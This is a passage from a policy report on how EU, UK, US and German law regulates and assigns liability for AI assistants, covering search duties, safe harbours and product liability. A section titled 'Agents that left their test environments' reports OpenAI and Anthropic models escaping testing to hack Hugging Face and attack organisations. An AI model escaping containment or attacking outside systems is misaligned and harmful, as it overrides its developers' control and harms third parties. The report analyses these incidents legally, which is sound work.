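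These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

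According to The Next Web, Leufer complained to Politico that the AI Act guidance gives "so-called existential risks" more weight than fundamental rights. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology raises a similar concern about enforcement in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026), saying that the Commission must not spend all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission could be tempted to do so because the AI Office has few staff and recent hacking incidents have attracted a lot of attention.

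The text of the act is broader than this criticism suggests. Its definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the European Commission mentions threats to fundamental rights in its own list. So the AI Office could ask a provider how its model affects vulnerable users.

But the definition also requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models and able to spread at scale. Political manipulation can qualify, since a more capable model may be more persuasive. Emotional dependency fits the definition badly, because people formed attachments to chatbots far weaker than today's, and a cheap companion app can cause the same harm as the best model. Testing a model may also miss harms that arise from the memory, search and payment tools a company adds around it, although the duty to assess risks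 extends to the model's use.

The AI Act and the DSA should leave no gap between them. DATUREX reproduces a recital under which a company that embeds a model in a designated search engine follows the DSA's risk-management rules, and regulators should presume that it has met the corresponding duties of the AI Act. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. So if the DSA does not cover ChatGPT's private conversations, the AI Act's duties should still apply to them.

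This works for a risk that counts as systemic under the AI Act. Dependency can still fall outside both laws if the Commission considers it unrelated to search under the DSA and not specific to powerful models under the AI Act. The easiest way to prevent that is to interpret the DSA broadly, since its list of risks already includes well-being and minors and does not depend on how capable the model is. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) has a similar preference for a different reason. He argues that generative AI shapes public discussion as search engines and social media do, and that the DSA suits those effects better than the AI Act, which concentrates on measurable risks. Even a broad interpretation would leave out small companion apps.

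### Agents that left their test environments

The Commission's first major dispute under its new powers concerns incidents much closer to the extreme risks in the code. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

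*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was "currently assessing" the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not announced an investigation by 6 December.

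The companies may have a good defence. The AI Act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He calls it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, also says that an unnamed Commission official agreed the Commission won't police the testing itself. But the official said the act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

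The comparison explains why somebody should have the power to act, but it doesn't show that the AI Act grants that power. The wording of Article 55 supports the Commission better, because it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from the *development* of these models as well as from their release. But an unreleased model may not legally be a general-purpose model, in which case Article 55 does not apply to it.

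The Commission may have a way around this. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider can place a model on the market by building it into a system that the provider puts into service. Some purely internal uses are excepted, but not those of models with systemic risk. The research exemption would be harder to invoke if OpenAI or Anthropic was already using the escaped model for its own work, but Scannell has the stronger argument if the company was only testing it.

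Even if the exemption applies, the hacked organisations can use the ordinary law on computer intrusion and negligence. A legal nonprofit has already sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach, a suit OpenAI calls completely without merit. The US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from both companies. A court can order compensation after a break-in, but under the exemption the EU would lack a clear power to inspect a laboratory's containment before another break-in happens.

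## What does the split reward companies for building?

A company can change which rules apply to its AI assistant by changing the product. An assistant without live search may avoid the duties of a search engine, and one without a share button may avoid those of a platform. Some of these changes save the company money without making anyone safer.

### Live search or memory: a worked example

In the EU and the UK, a company whose assistant uses live search takes on safety duties that it may avoid if the assistant answers only from what it learned in training. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

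Suppose a firm's assistant gives 100 million answers a year, and live search cuts the number that are false and harmful from 40 per million to 20. Each harmful answer costs the firm an average of €500 in claims, and complying with the search duties costs €3 million a year.

| | Without live search | With live search |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Claims | €2 million | €1 million |
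| Search duties | None | €3 million |
| Total legal cost | €2 million | €4 million |

Live search halves the harm and saves €1 million in claims, but the legal duties that come with it cost more than that, so a firm that counts only legal costs leaves it out. Claims grow with the number of answers, while the duties have a fixed yearly cost. Search saves €10,000 in claims per million answers, so the savings exceed the cost of the duties once the firm gives more than 300 million answers a year.

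That figure depends heavily on how many victims claim. If only one harmful answer in ten led to a €500 claim, the average cost per harmful answer would fall to €50 and the firm would need 3 billion answers. A claim rate that low is plausible, since many people never find out what an assistant has written about them. But one case like that of Wolf River, the solar company that put its damages at over $100 million, would cost more than everything in the table.

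The DSA's user threshold makes the problem smaller than the example suggests. The strictest duties start at 45 million monthly users, and a person counts as a user of a search engine only after submitting a query, so a search engine at the threshold handles at least 540 million queries a year. On the numbers in the table, a company that size would already save money by keeping search. UK search duties have no minimum size, so a small British assistant is more likely to face the same choice as the firm in the example, though its duties would cost far less than €3 million.

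A company can also keep live search but use it less. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 searched the web on 140 of the prompts and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3, its searches fell from 634 to 478. If the Commission counts only people who see search results, a company near the threshold could lower its user count by editing a few lines of instructions. The differences between these models may have nothing to do with the law, since searching also takes time and money.

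Liability gives companies the opposite incentive, to build assistants that search. When an assistant has searched, the company can point to the page the assistant summarised, which helps the company under Section 230 and perhaps in a German court that follows the Berlin reasoning. The company has no such argument when the model invents something from memory.

The example's largest omission is revenue. The €2 million difference between the two designs is two cents per answer, so the firm should keep search if it earns more than that per answer after running costs. Users want search. OpenAI's count of people using ChatGPT search in the EU more than quadrupled in 18 months, and Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all ran searches on a growing share of prompts. Running costs may influence companies more than legal costs do. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance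 on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), a test on shipping rules, turning on search for one model multiplied the cost of a set of lookups by 538 and raised the model's score by 5.6 percentage points.

The example also treats the duties only as an expense, although they prevent some harm if a risk assessment leads the firm to fix a fault.

### Does live search make answers safer?

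To check the example's assumption that search halves harmful answers, someone would have to count harmful answers, which are rare and hard to recognise. Researchers have mostly measured whether answers are correct or whether the cited pages support them.

Amani and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They took the prompts for which each model had chosen to search and reran them with search turned off. An AI judge then scored the answers for factuality on a scale up to 5.

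| Model | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Search helped three of the four models, while Claude's score declined slightly. The judge's scores were within one point of human ratings only 67 to 77 percent of the time, so that decline may mean little.

How much search helps depends on the question. In the shipping test, search raised the scores of three small models by an average of 25 percentage points when the answer was an entry in a published list. But *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, found that search did not significantly improve the results of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. When models searched, they sometimes left out critical information that they had included without searching.

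Search can also make a model answer questions it should decline. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search improves accuracy on questions that have an answer but makes models worse at declining those that don't. A model that might otherwise say it has no information about a local builder may, with search, put together an answer from whatever it finds.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) describes a similar pattern. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests leading chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, as chatbots adopted live search, the share of questions they did not answer fell from 31 percent to zero, and the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18 to 35 percent. NewsGuard blames the rise on unreliable web pages, but the models changed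 in other ways that year. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the share of answers repeating a false claim was just over 28 percent by January 2026.

A later experiment was more favourable to chatbots. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left the stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries above those results did so most often.

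The best-known accuracy figure comes from Oumi, an AI company that tested Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times*. It ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the *Times* article, reports that 85 percent of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. In Google's own tests, the newer model gave incorrect information 28 percent of the time without search. That suggests searching makes the model much more accurate, although the two tests may not be comparable.

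An error rate of 9 percent means 90,000 wrong answers per million, compared with 20 harmful ones in the worked example. Both figures can be right because most errors harm nobody. For example, Google gave the year the Bob Marley Museum opened as 1987 instead of 1986.

News questions are harder. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers by the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Significant sourcing problems affected 31 percent of the answers, and significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent. The answers date from May and June 2025, so newer models may do better. The broadcasters did not test the assistants without search.

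### Whether the cited pages support the answer

Studies of citations are especially relevant to liability because claims that appear on none of the cited pages are the hardest for a company to defend. The publishers in Munich won largely because of such claims.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected AI Overviews for trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, divided the text into single claims, and checked each claim against every page the overview cited. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Overviews on 3,611 health questions in September 2026. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with live search on 11,200 questions from expert forums.

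| Study | What the researchers checked | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in AI Overviews | 11.0% |
| Seo and colleagues | 761,495 citations by ten models | 30.6% |
| Oumi | Claims in AI Overviews on factual questions | 33% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in AI Overviews on health | 43.3% |

These results differ so much partly because the teams used different questions. Two thirds of the searches that Xu and colleagues used were about sports or entertainment, while Agnoli and colleagues used long, conversational questions like those a worried patient might ask. Each team also used different software to judge whether sources supported the claims. Xu and colleagues could not read social media pages, and they calculate that their figure might fall to 5.3 percent if those pages supported every claim in the overviews that cited them. Oumi sells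 tools for building this kind of checking software, so it benefits from finding a problem.

An unsupported claim can still be true. Oumi found that 56 percent of the correct overviews in February linked to pages that did not fully support them, up from 37 percent in October. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the citations supported an overview and how accurate it was by doctors' standards. For some questions, doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2 percent of the overviews for those questions contained one. Overviews lacked citations more often on high-risk questions (17.6 percent) than on low-risk ones (6.4 percent).

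Live search therefore probably makes answers more accurate on average, especially about recent events and published facts. That supports the worked example in treating live search as reducing harm, but the size of the reduction is still a guess.

### Quoting or paraphrasing

A company that quotes a web page is in a stronger legal position than one that paraphrases it, clearly under Section 230 and probably in Germany. Copyright law instead favors paraphrasing, because it protects an author's wording but not the facts, so publishers can sue over long quotations.

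Quotation is usually safer for the builder, because the model can't distort words it copies in full. But a model that quotes a bad source repeats its errors exactly. Seo and colleagues found that 27.1 percent of citations came from a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. The models that represented their sources accurately were often worse at choosing them. Claude Haiku misrepresented its source in only 12.3 percent of citations, but 30.1 percent of its sources were unsuitable. For GPT-5, the figures were 42.3 and 8.0 percent.

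Planting a false source is easy. According to the Miami Herald, the BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post claiming he had beaten other technology journalists at a fictional hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google's AI ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Quoting the post would have misled readers just as much. Section 230 gives companies little reason to prefer reliable pages, because it protects quotations from unreliable ones too.

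### Sharing or private chat

A company can avoid the UK's user-to-user duties and the EU's platform duties by keeping every conversation private.

Private chat limits how far a false accusation or an abusive image spreads, but it also hides mistakes from people who might correct them. If the user shares the chat about the builder, one of the neighbours may tell the builder, who can then complain. If the user cancels the contract without showing anyone the answer, the builder may never learn why. Private chat also does nothing to prevent emotional dependency. Leaving out the share button therefore makes some people safer and others worse off, but under the UK act it always helps a company that has no live search or pornography.

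### Checking stored files or not looking

A European host must act on any illegal material it finds, even in a voluntary check, so it has a reason not to look at what users store. Section 230 has no such requirement, so an American company takes less legal risk by looking.

The UK's Online Safety Act encourages checks on services where users share material. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Private storage alone does not bring a service under the act.

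Checking uploads helps protect people who appear in abusive images, but it reduces users' privacy somewhat, and a false match could lead a company to close an innocent person's account. Matching uploads against a list of known abusive images is easier to justify than having a model read every document for signs of wrongdoing.

### One company or two

Many assistants run on a model that another company built. In the United States, this could give the company running the assistant a further Section 230 argument, because the model's developer is a separate legal entity and might count as "another information content provider". The argument is stronger than blaming the software itself, but it weakens if that company helped to create the answer, for example by writing detailed instructions for the model. The developer could face the claim instead if the company running the assistant can show that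 the developer's model was to blame.

German courts have given companies less reason to separate. The Hamburg court held xAI responsible for Grok's statement partly because xAI presented it on an account it operated, and that reasoning would also apply to a company that rented its model. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes how Air Canada tried to disown its chatbot as a "separate legal entity". The airline lost, but its chatbot was not a real company, so the case does not settle what happens when a separate company develops the model.

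Separating the companies can make a product harder to fix. The company that runs the assistant receives the complaints but may be unable to retrain the model, and the developer, which can retrain it, may never see the conversations. However, a specialist firm can add safeguards the developer would not have thought of, such as a medical company's rules on dosage.

### Warnings or corrections

Warnings are easy to add, and they helped OpenAI win *Walters* in Georgia. They count for less in Germany, where failing to act on a complaint also weakens a company's defence, so companies there have a stronger reason to correct answers.

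Correction is also safer, because users cannot tell from a general warning which sentence is wrong. The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. In NPR's experiment, Meta's assistant repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers and did not say until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

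Correcting an assistant is harder than correcting a newspaper, because the model may write the same falsehood again in different words. A company can block all answers about the builder, but this also removes accurate information. Adding the builder's correction to the model's input whenever someone asks about the builder would be better, though the company would first have to decide whether the correction is accurate.

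### Have companies changed their products because of the law?

X restricted Grok soon after Ofcom intervened. In early January, X had responded to the sexual images by threatening consequences for people who used Grok to make illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) reports that by 15 January, three days after the investigation opened, X said it had taken measures to stop people from using the Grok account to create intimate images.

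The timing suggests the investigation mattered, but X was also facing very bad publicity, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects. The measures Ofcom described concerned Grok's account on X, where the UK duties applied most clearly.

Ofcom also credits its enforcement with changes at other companies. Pornography sites introduced age checks, and services that people had used to distribute child sexual abuse material began matching uploads against known images. This is better evidence that the law caused the changes, since they correspond to particular duties, although Ofcom has an interest in presenting its work as effective.

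Google's withdrawal of Gemma is harder to interpret because the company faced legal risk and political pressure at the same time. Gemma is a model that developers can download and build into their own products. In autumn 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had generated a false rape allegation against her, and Google removed it from AI Studio, its website for developers. Google said it had never meant Gemma for consumers or factual questions (Fortune, 2025). The activist Robby Starbuck was already suing Google over false statements by its AI.

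After the withdrawal, developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface, according to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, and many had their own copies. Members of the public were less likely to get a false answer directly from Google, but other companies' products could still produce one.

Google also withholds AI Overviews on some subjects. It says it limits them on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing topics, but it does not publish the criteria. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 13.7 percent of the searches they ran, with rates of 7.5 percent for politics, 9.6 percent for law and government, and 26.6 percent for health.

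Concern about accusations of political bias seems to explain this pattern better than fear of lawsuits. A false health answer can injure someone who then sues, while a false account of a candidate's policies rarely gives anyone a legal claim. If Google were mainly avoiding liability, it would have more reason to withhold health answers than political ones. The way people phrase searches may also account for some of the difference, because overviews appeared on 64.7 percent of searches worded as questions but only 9.5 percent of the rest.

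Publicity alone can lead a company to change its product. Nobody had threatened to sue Microsoft over Bing's AI summaries, but after NPR showed the company the searches on which they had failed, those searches stopped producing summaries.

The companies in these cases mostly removed or restricted a feature, though a few cases cannot show how often companies redesign products for legal reasons. Schneier and Sanders hope that liability will instead make Google invest until serious errors become extremely rare. Their example is the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom an AI Overview falsely identified as a sex offender. They accept that some AI products may become unprofitable if companies are liable for what those products write. But a company can also reduce its liability by refusing to answer questions about named people, which would protect MacIsaac and the builder but leave users with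 a good reason to ask without an answer.

### Can a safety filter be used against the company?

Companies have long worried that filtering content will make them look responsible for all of it. In 1995, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it screened its message boards for offensive language. A competitor that screened nothing had escaped liability a few years earlier. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly to reverse the Prodigy decision.

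Legislators wrote Section 230(c)(2) and its European counterpart, Article 7 of the DSA, to protect companies that moderate other people's material. Neither provision makes clear what a court should conclude from a company's filter on text that its own model generates.

Blackburn used Google's safeguards against it in this way. In a letter published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), she wrote that Gemini, Google's main model, did not invent an allegation when asked the same question. She concluded that Google knew how to prevent the harm and had chosen to release Gemma without the necessary safeguards. By her account, Google's position was that all language models produce such errors.

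Her comparison is reasonable evidence that Google could have prevented this answer, but it does not prove that Google could prevent every false accusation, since Starbuck's lawsuit also covers statements by Gemini.

Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the company had been negligent, and most states have similar rules. But a court can admit the improvement for other purposes, such as proving, if the company disputes it, that the company controlled the product or could have taken precautions. The rule also does not cover safeguards that already existed in another product, such as those Blackburn relied on.

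Even so, an assistant company has little to gain by leaving out filters. Courts can find control without them. The Munich judges emphasised that only Google could influence its algorithms, which is true whether or not it filters the results. For text its own model writes, the company probably has no safe harbour to lose by filtering, and a missing filter would help a claimant who has to prove negligence at least as much as an imperfect one would.

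## What remedies are proposed, and how would each treat the same assistant?

Lawmakers and scholars have proposed five main ways to deal with an assistant that fits several legal categories. Lawmakers could keep the categories and classify each function separately, apply the strictest safety duties to the whole assistant, write a new category for generative services, treat the assistant as a product like a car or a kettle, or change the safe harbours.

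Suppose the false claim about a fraud conviction costs the builder €8,000 in lost work before the builder learns of it. The builder then sends the assistant company an official certificate showing no criminal record, but the assistant repeats the claim and the builder loses another €4,000. The table shows whether the builder could recover each sum from the company under each remedy. Where a remedy gives the builder nothing, existing defamation and negligence law would usually still apply.

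| Remedy | The first €8,000 | The later €4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Classify each function separately | If the builder proves a case under general law | The same, with better evidence of fault |
| Strictest safety duties for the whole product | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
| New category for generative services | Adds nothing in current versions | Adds nothing in current versions |
| EU product liability | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
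| US product liability under the proposed AI LEAD Act | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| No Section 230 protection for generative AI | If the builder proves defamation | The same, with better evidence of fault |
| Protection for companies that correct errors | Only if the law preserves claims for proven losses | If the builder proves defamation |

### Classify each function separately

The European Commission and most courts already work this way, so this remedy needs no new legislation. It also treats competitors alike. An AI company that stores the kitchen contract has the same protection as a cloud-storage company that does, and neither has a safe harbour for accusations it writes itself.

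But one sentence can combine several functions. Suppose the assistant writes that the builder "has a fraud conviction, poor reviews and a habit of overcharging you". It may have invented the conviction, found the reviews through live search and taken the claim about overcharging from a saved note. A court can separate these claims only if it knows where each came from.

Legislators could require companies to record, for each answer, whether the assistant searched, which pages it read and which notes it used. Those records would make the builder's case much easier to prove, though they would also be a detailed log of users' private conversations. They would not help with harm that results from several lawful steps.

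### Apply the strictest safety duties to the whole product

Lorente and Gardhouse want OpenAI to assess and reduce ChatGPT's risks as both a search engine and a platform. If the Commission accepted the argument that chat is a "related system" of search, it could require some of this without a second designation.

They justify this by comparing risks. A social network spreads illegal material by recommending and sharing it, while ChatGPT writes something new for one person. They consider the risk from ChatGPT comparably serious because it can adapt its text to what that person wants and understands. They also cite research showing that visits to health information websites have fallen by 31 percent since June 2024, which suggests that many people now ask an assistant their health questions instead.

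Abiri would go further and regulate search engines, social media and generative AI together as "digital media platforms". He also discusses treating AI companies as information fiduciaries, which would have to protect their users' interests, especially in handling personal data. This duty might stop an assistant from recommending a kitchen firm in return for commission, but it would not help the builder, who is not the AI company's user.

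The main difficulty is that a small feature could change the rules for the whole product. If publishing custom assistants brought it all under a platform's duties, a company might remove that feature instead of complying. Some duties also make little sense outside their original setting. A platform has to give users reasons when it removes their posts, but it isn't clear how that duty would apply to an assistant that declines to write an email.

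The builder would benefit indirectly. The company would also have to assess the risk of false accusations in answers that involve no search, but the builder would receive nothing from any fine.

Applying the same principle to liability would be a mistake. If the rule for a company's own words covered the whole product, the company would be liable for any letter a user uploaded, which safe harbours exist to prevent.

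### Write a new category for generative services

Section 216A of the UK's Online Safety Act lets ministers create such a category, and other legislators are writing rules that name chatbots directly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law, SB 1119, that requires operators of companion chatbots to have crisis protocols and parental controls and to undergo outside child-safety audits.

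The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026. It would set a minimum age of 15 for accounts on social networks and video-sharing sites, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. It would also apply safety-by-design duties to AI chatbots, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026). The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

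These rules reach products that the older categories miss, such as companion apps with no search and no share button.

Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer, argues in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’* that the Act is already too prescriptive and that rules tailored to chatbots would complicate it further. He favours laws that set objectives and let companies choose how to meet them. Such laws would probably stay useful for longer, but small companies might find it harder to know whether they had done enough to comply.

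A law that creates a new category must also define what it covers. Word processors, online shops and search engines now generate text, so a law on "generative services" might cover most software. A law on companion chatbots is easier to apply but leaves out people who become attached to a general assistant.

The builder gains nothing from the current versions, which focus on children and illegal content. Legislators could add a duty to handle complaints from people an assistant describes falsely. That would suit the builder better than the EU AI Act, whose duties for powerful models address systemic risks rather than individual complaints.

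### Treat the assistant as a product: the EU directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). It is hard to say whether the directive covers assistants already on the market, because companies replace the underlying models so often. A court might treat a major new version as a new product.

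Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. A little under four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's parliament passed its law in October, which makes at least four of the 27. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't use the directive directly against a private company.

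Software is a product under the directive however the company supplies it, so an assistant that runs in the cloud qualifies. The directive exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use it, what it may learn after release, and any special needs of its intended users. A court would therefore expect more safeguards in a chatbot for lonely teenagers than in one for accountants. Nicolas notes that courts will also consider updates, since a manufacturer can fix software after selling it.

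The rules on evidence may matter most for AI. An injured person who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include safety tests and internal reports about similar failures. Reed Smith warns that companies may have to organise this material into an understandable form. If a company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

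A court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can still try to rebut these presumptions, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*.

Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Germany is keeping this defence, while Finland will continue to exclude it. The defence should rarely excuse facts invented by an assistant, because AI companies have warned users about them for years. It might help a company whose model fails in a way no researcher had seen before.

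All of this applies only to listed types of damage, which are death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use for professional purposes. Inside Privacy notes that the list includes psychological harm and property damage of any amount. The psychological harm must be medically recognised, so people still could not claim for milder emotional dependency.

Under the directive, the user can claim for lost data if the assistant deletes their family photographs while tidying their files. They cannot claim if it pays the kitchen deposit to the wrong firm, because that loss is purely financial. For the same reason, the builder cannot claim for lost work.

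The European Parliament is divided over whether this is enough. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier in some cases to prove that a company's carelessness caused an AI system's harmful output. The proposal covered every kind of damage that national law recognises, so it might have helped the builder.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in an October 2026 debate. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to also cover testing and development, which could include agents that escape from a laboratory. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly gives powers to regulators and doesn't compensate anyone, so it can't replace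 liability rules.

### Product claims in American courts

The leading American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando allowed most of her claims to go ahead, including product liability claims.

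Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of reliable age checks, but she did not treat the ideas expressed in the conversations as a product. Character Technologies argued that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech, but Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that they were speech. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as an alleged component supplier.

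In January 2026, Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google, so no appeals court will review the ruling. It came from one trial judge, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. No decision reported by early December 2026 has settled whether American law treats an assistant as a product.

The lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents could test the theory on a general assistant. They sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging defective design and negligence. They say ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's own systems flagged hundreds of his messages without ending the conversations. OpenAI denies liability. It says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards in breach of its terms. It has also raised Section 230.

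A product claim suits this kind of case because it focuses on choices the company made for every user, such as whether the assistant ends a dangerous conversation or how it responds to signs of distress. The family doesn't have to show that any particular sentence was false.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would write the theory into federal law by classifying AI systems as products. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. A business that deploys someone else's system could be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill as introduced counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so, unlike the EU directive, it might cover the builder's losses.

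### Why product law fits libel badly

Courts in Europe and the United States have generally refused to treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's recitals also exclude information.

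An American appeals court reached a similar result in 1991, in a case about two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The court contrasted the guide with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. An assistant resembles both the guide and the charts, so if it gives wrong wiring instructions and the new kitchen burns down, a court could treat the instructions as bad information or as the output of defective software.

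Defamation is a further problem because product law often imposes liability without fault. Since 1974, the US Supreme Court has barred states from doing that for defamation on matters of public concern, because publishers might avoid saying true things for fear of making a mistake. A law that made AI companies strictly liable for every false statement would face the same objection. The AI LEAD Act covers reputational injury, and that part might not survive a constitutional challenge for this reason.

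It is also hard to decide what would make the assistant defective in the builder's case. One invented conviction among millions of accurate answers does not prove the design unsafe. The builder would need evidence of how often the assistant makes such mistakes and what a better design would have cost, whereas in a defamation case the builder can focus on one sentence.

### Remove or repeal Section 230

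In 2023, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The bill would have stopped Section 230 from limiting claims based on conduct that involved "the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". Hawley tried to pass the bill without a formal vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected.

When the assistant invented an accusation, the bill would mostly have confirmed what many lawyers already think the law is. It would have mattered more when the assistant accurately summarized a false page, because the company currently has a respectable Section 230 argument there. The builder would still have had to prove defamation.

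The word "use" makes the bill too broad. Suppose a social network uses AI to translate a user's post that accuses the builder of fraud. The accusation comes entirely from the user, but the network might lose its protection because the builder's claim against it involves the use of generative AI. A better bill would remove protection only for what the model adds.

Senators Lindsey Graham and Durbin proposed a much broader bill in December 2025 that would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Supporters hope the deadline will force technology companies to negotiate a replacement. Repeal would be a poor remedy for false AI-written answers because it would change little for text that a company's own model invents. It would mainly expose companies to liability for users' files, links to other people's pages and shared posts.

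Other members of Congress have focused on companies' duties rather than on changing the safe harbour. A House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

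Child-safety bills have advanced further. The House has passed one package, and a Senate committee has approved four proposals that deal partly with AI chatbots. Several senators consider the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026) reports that some hoped in November to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill.

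| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
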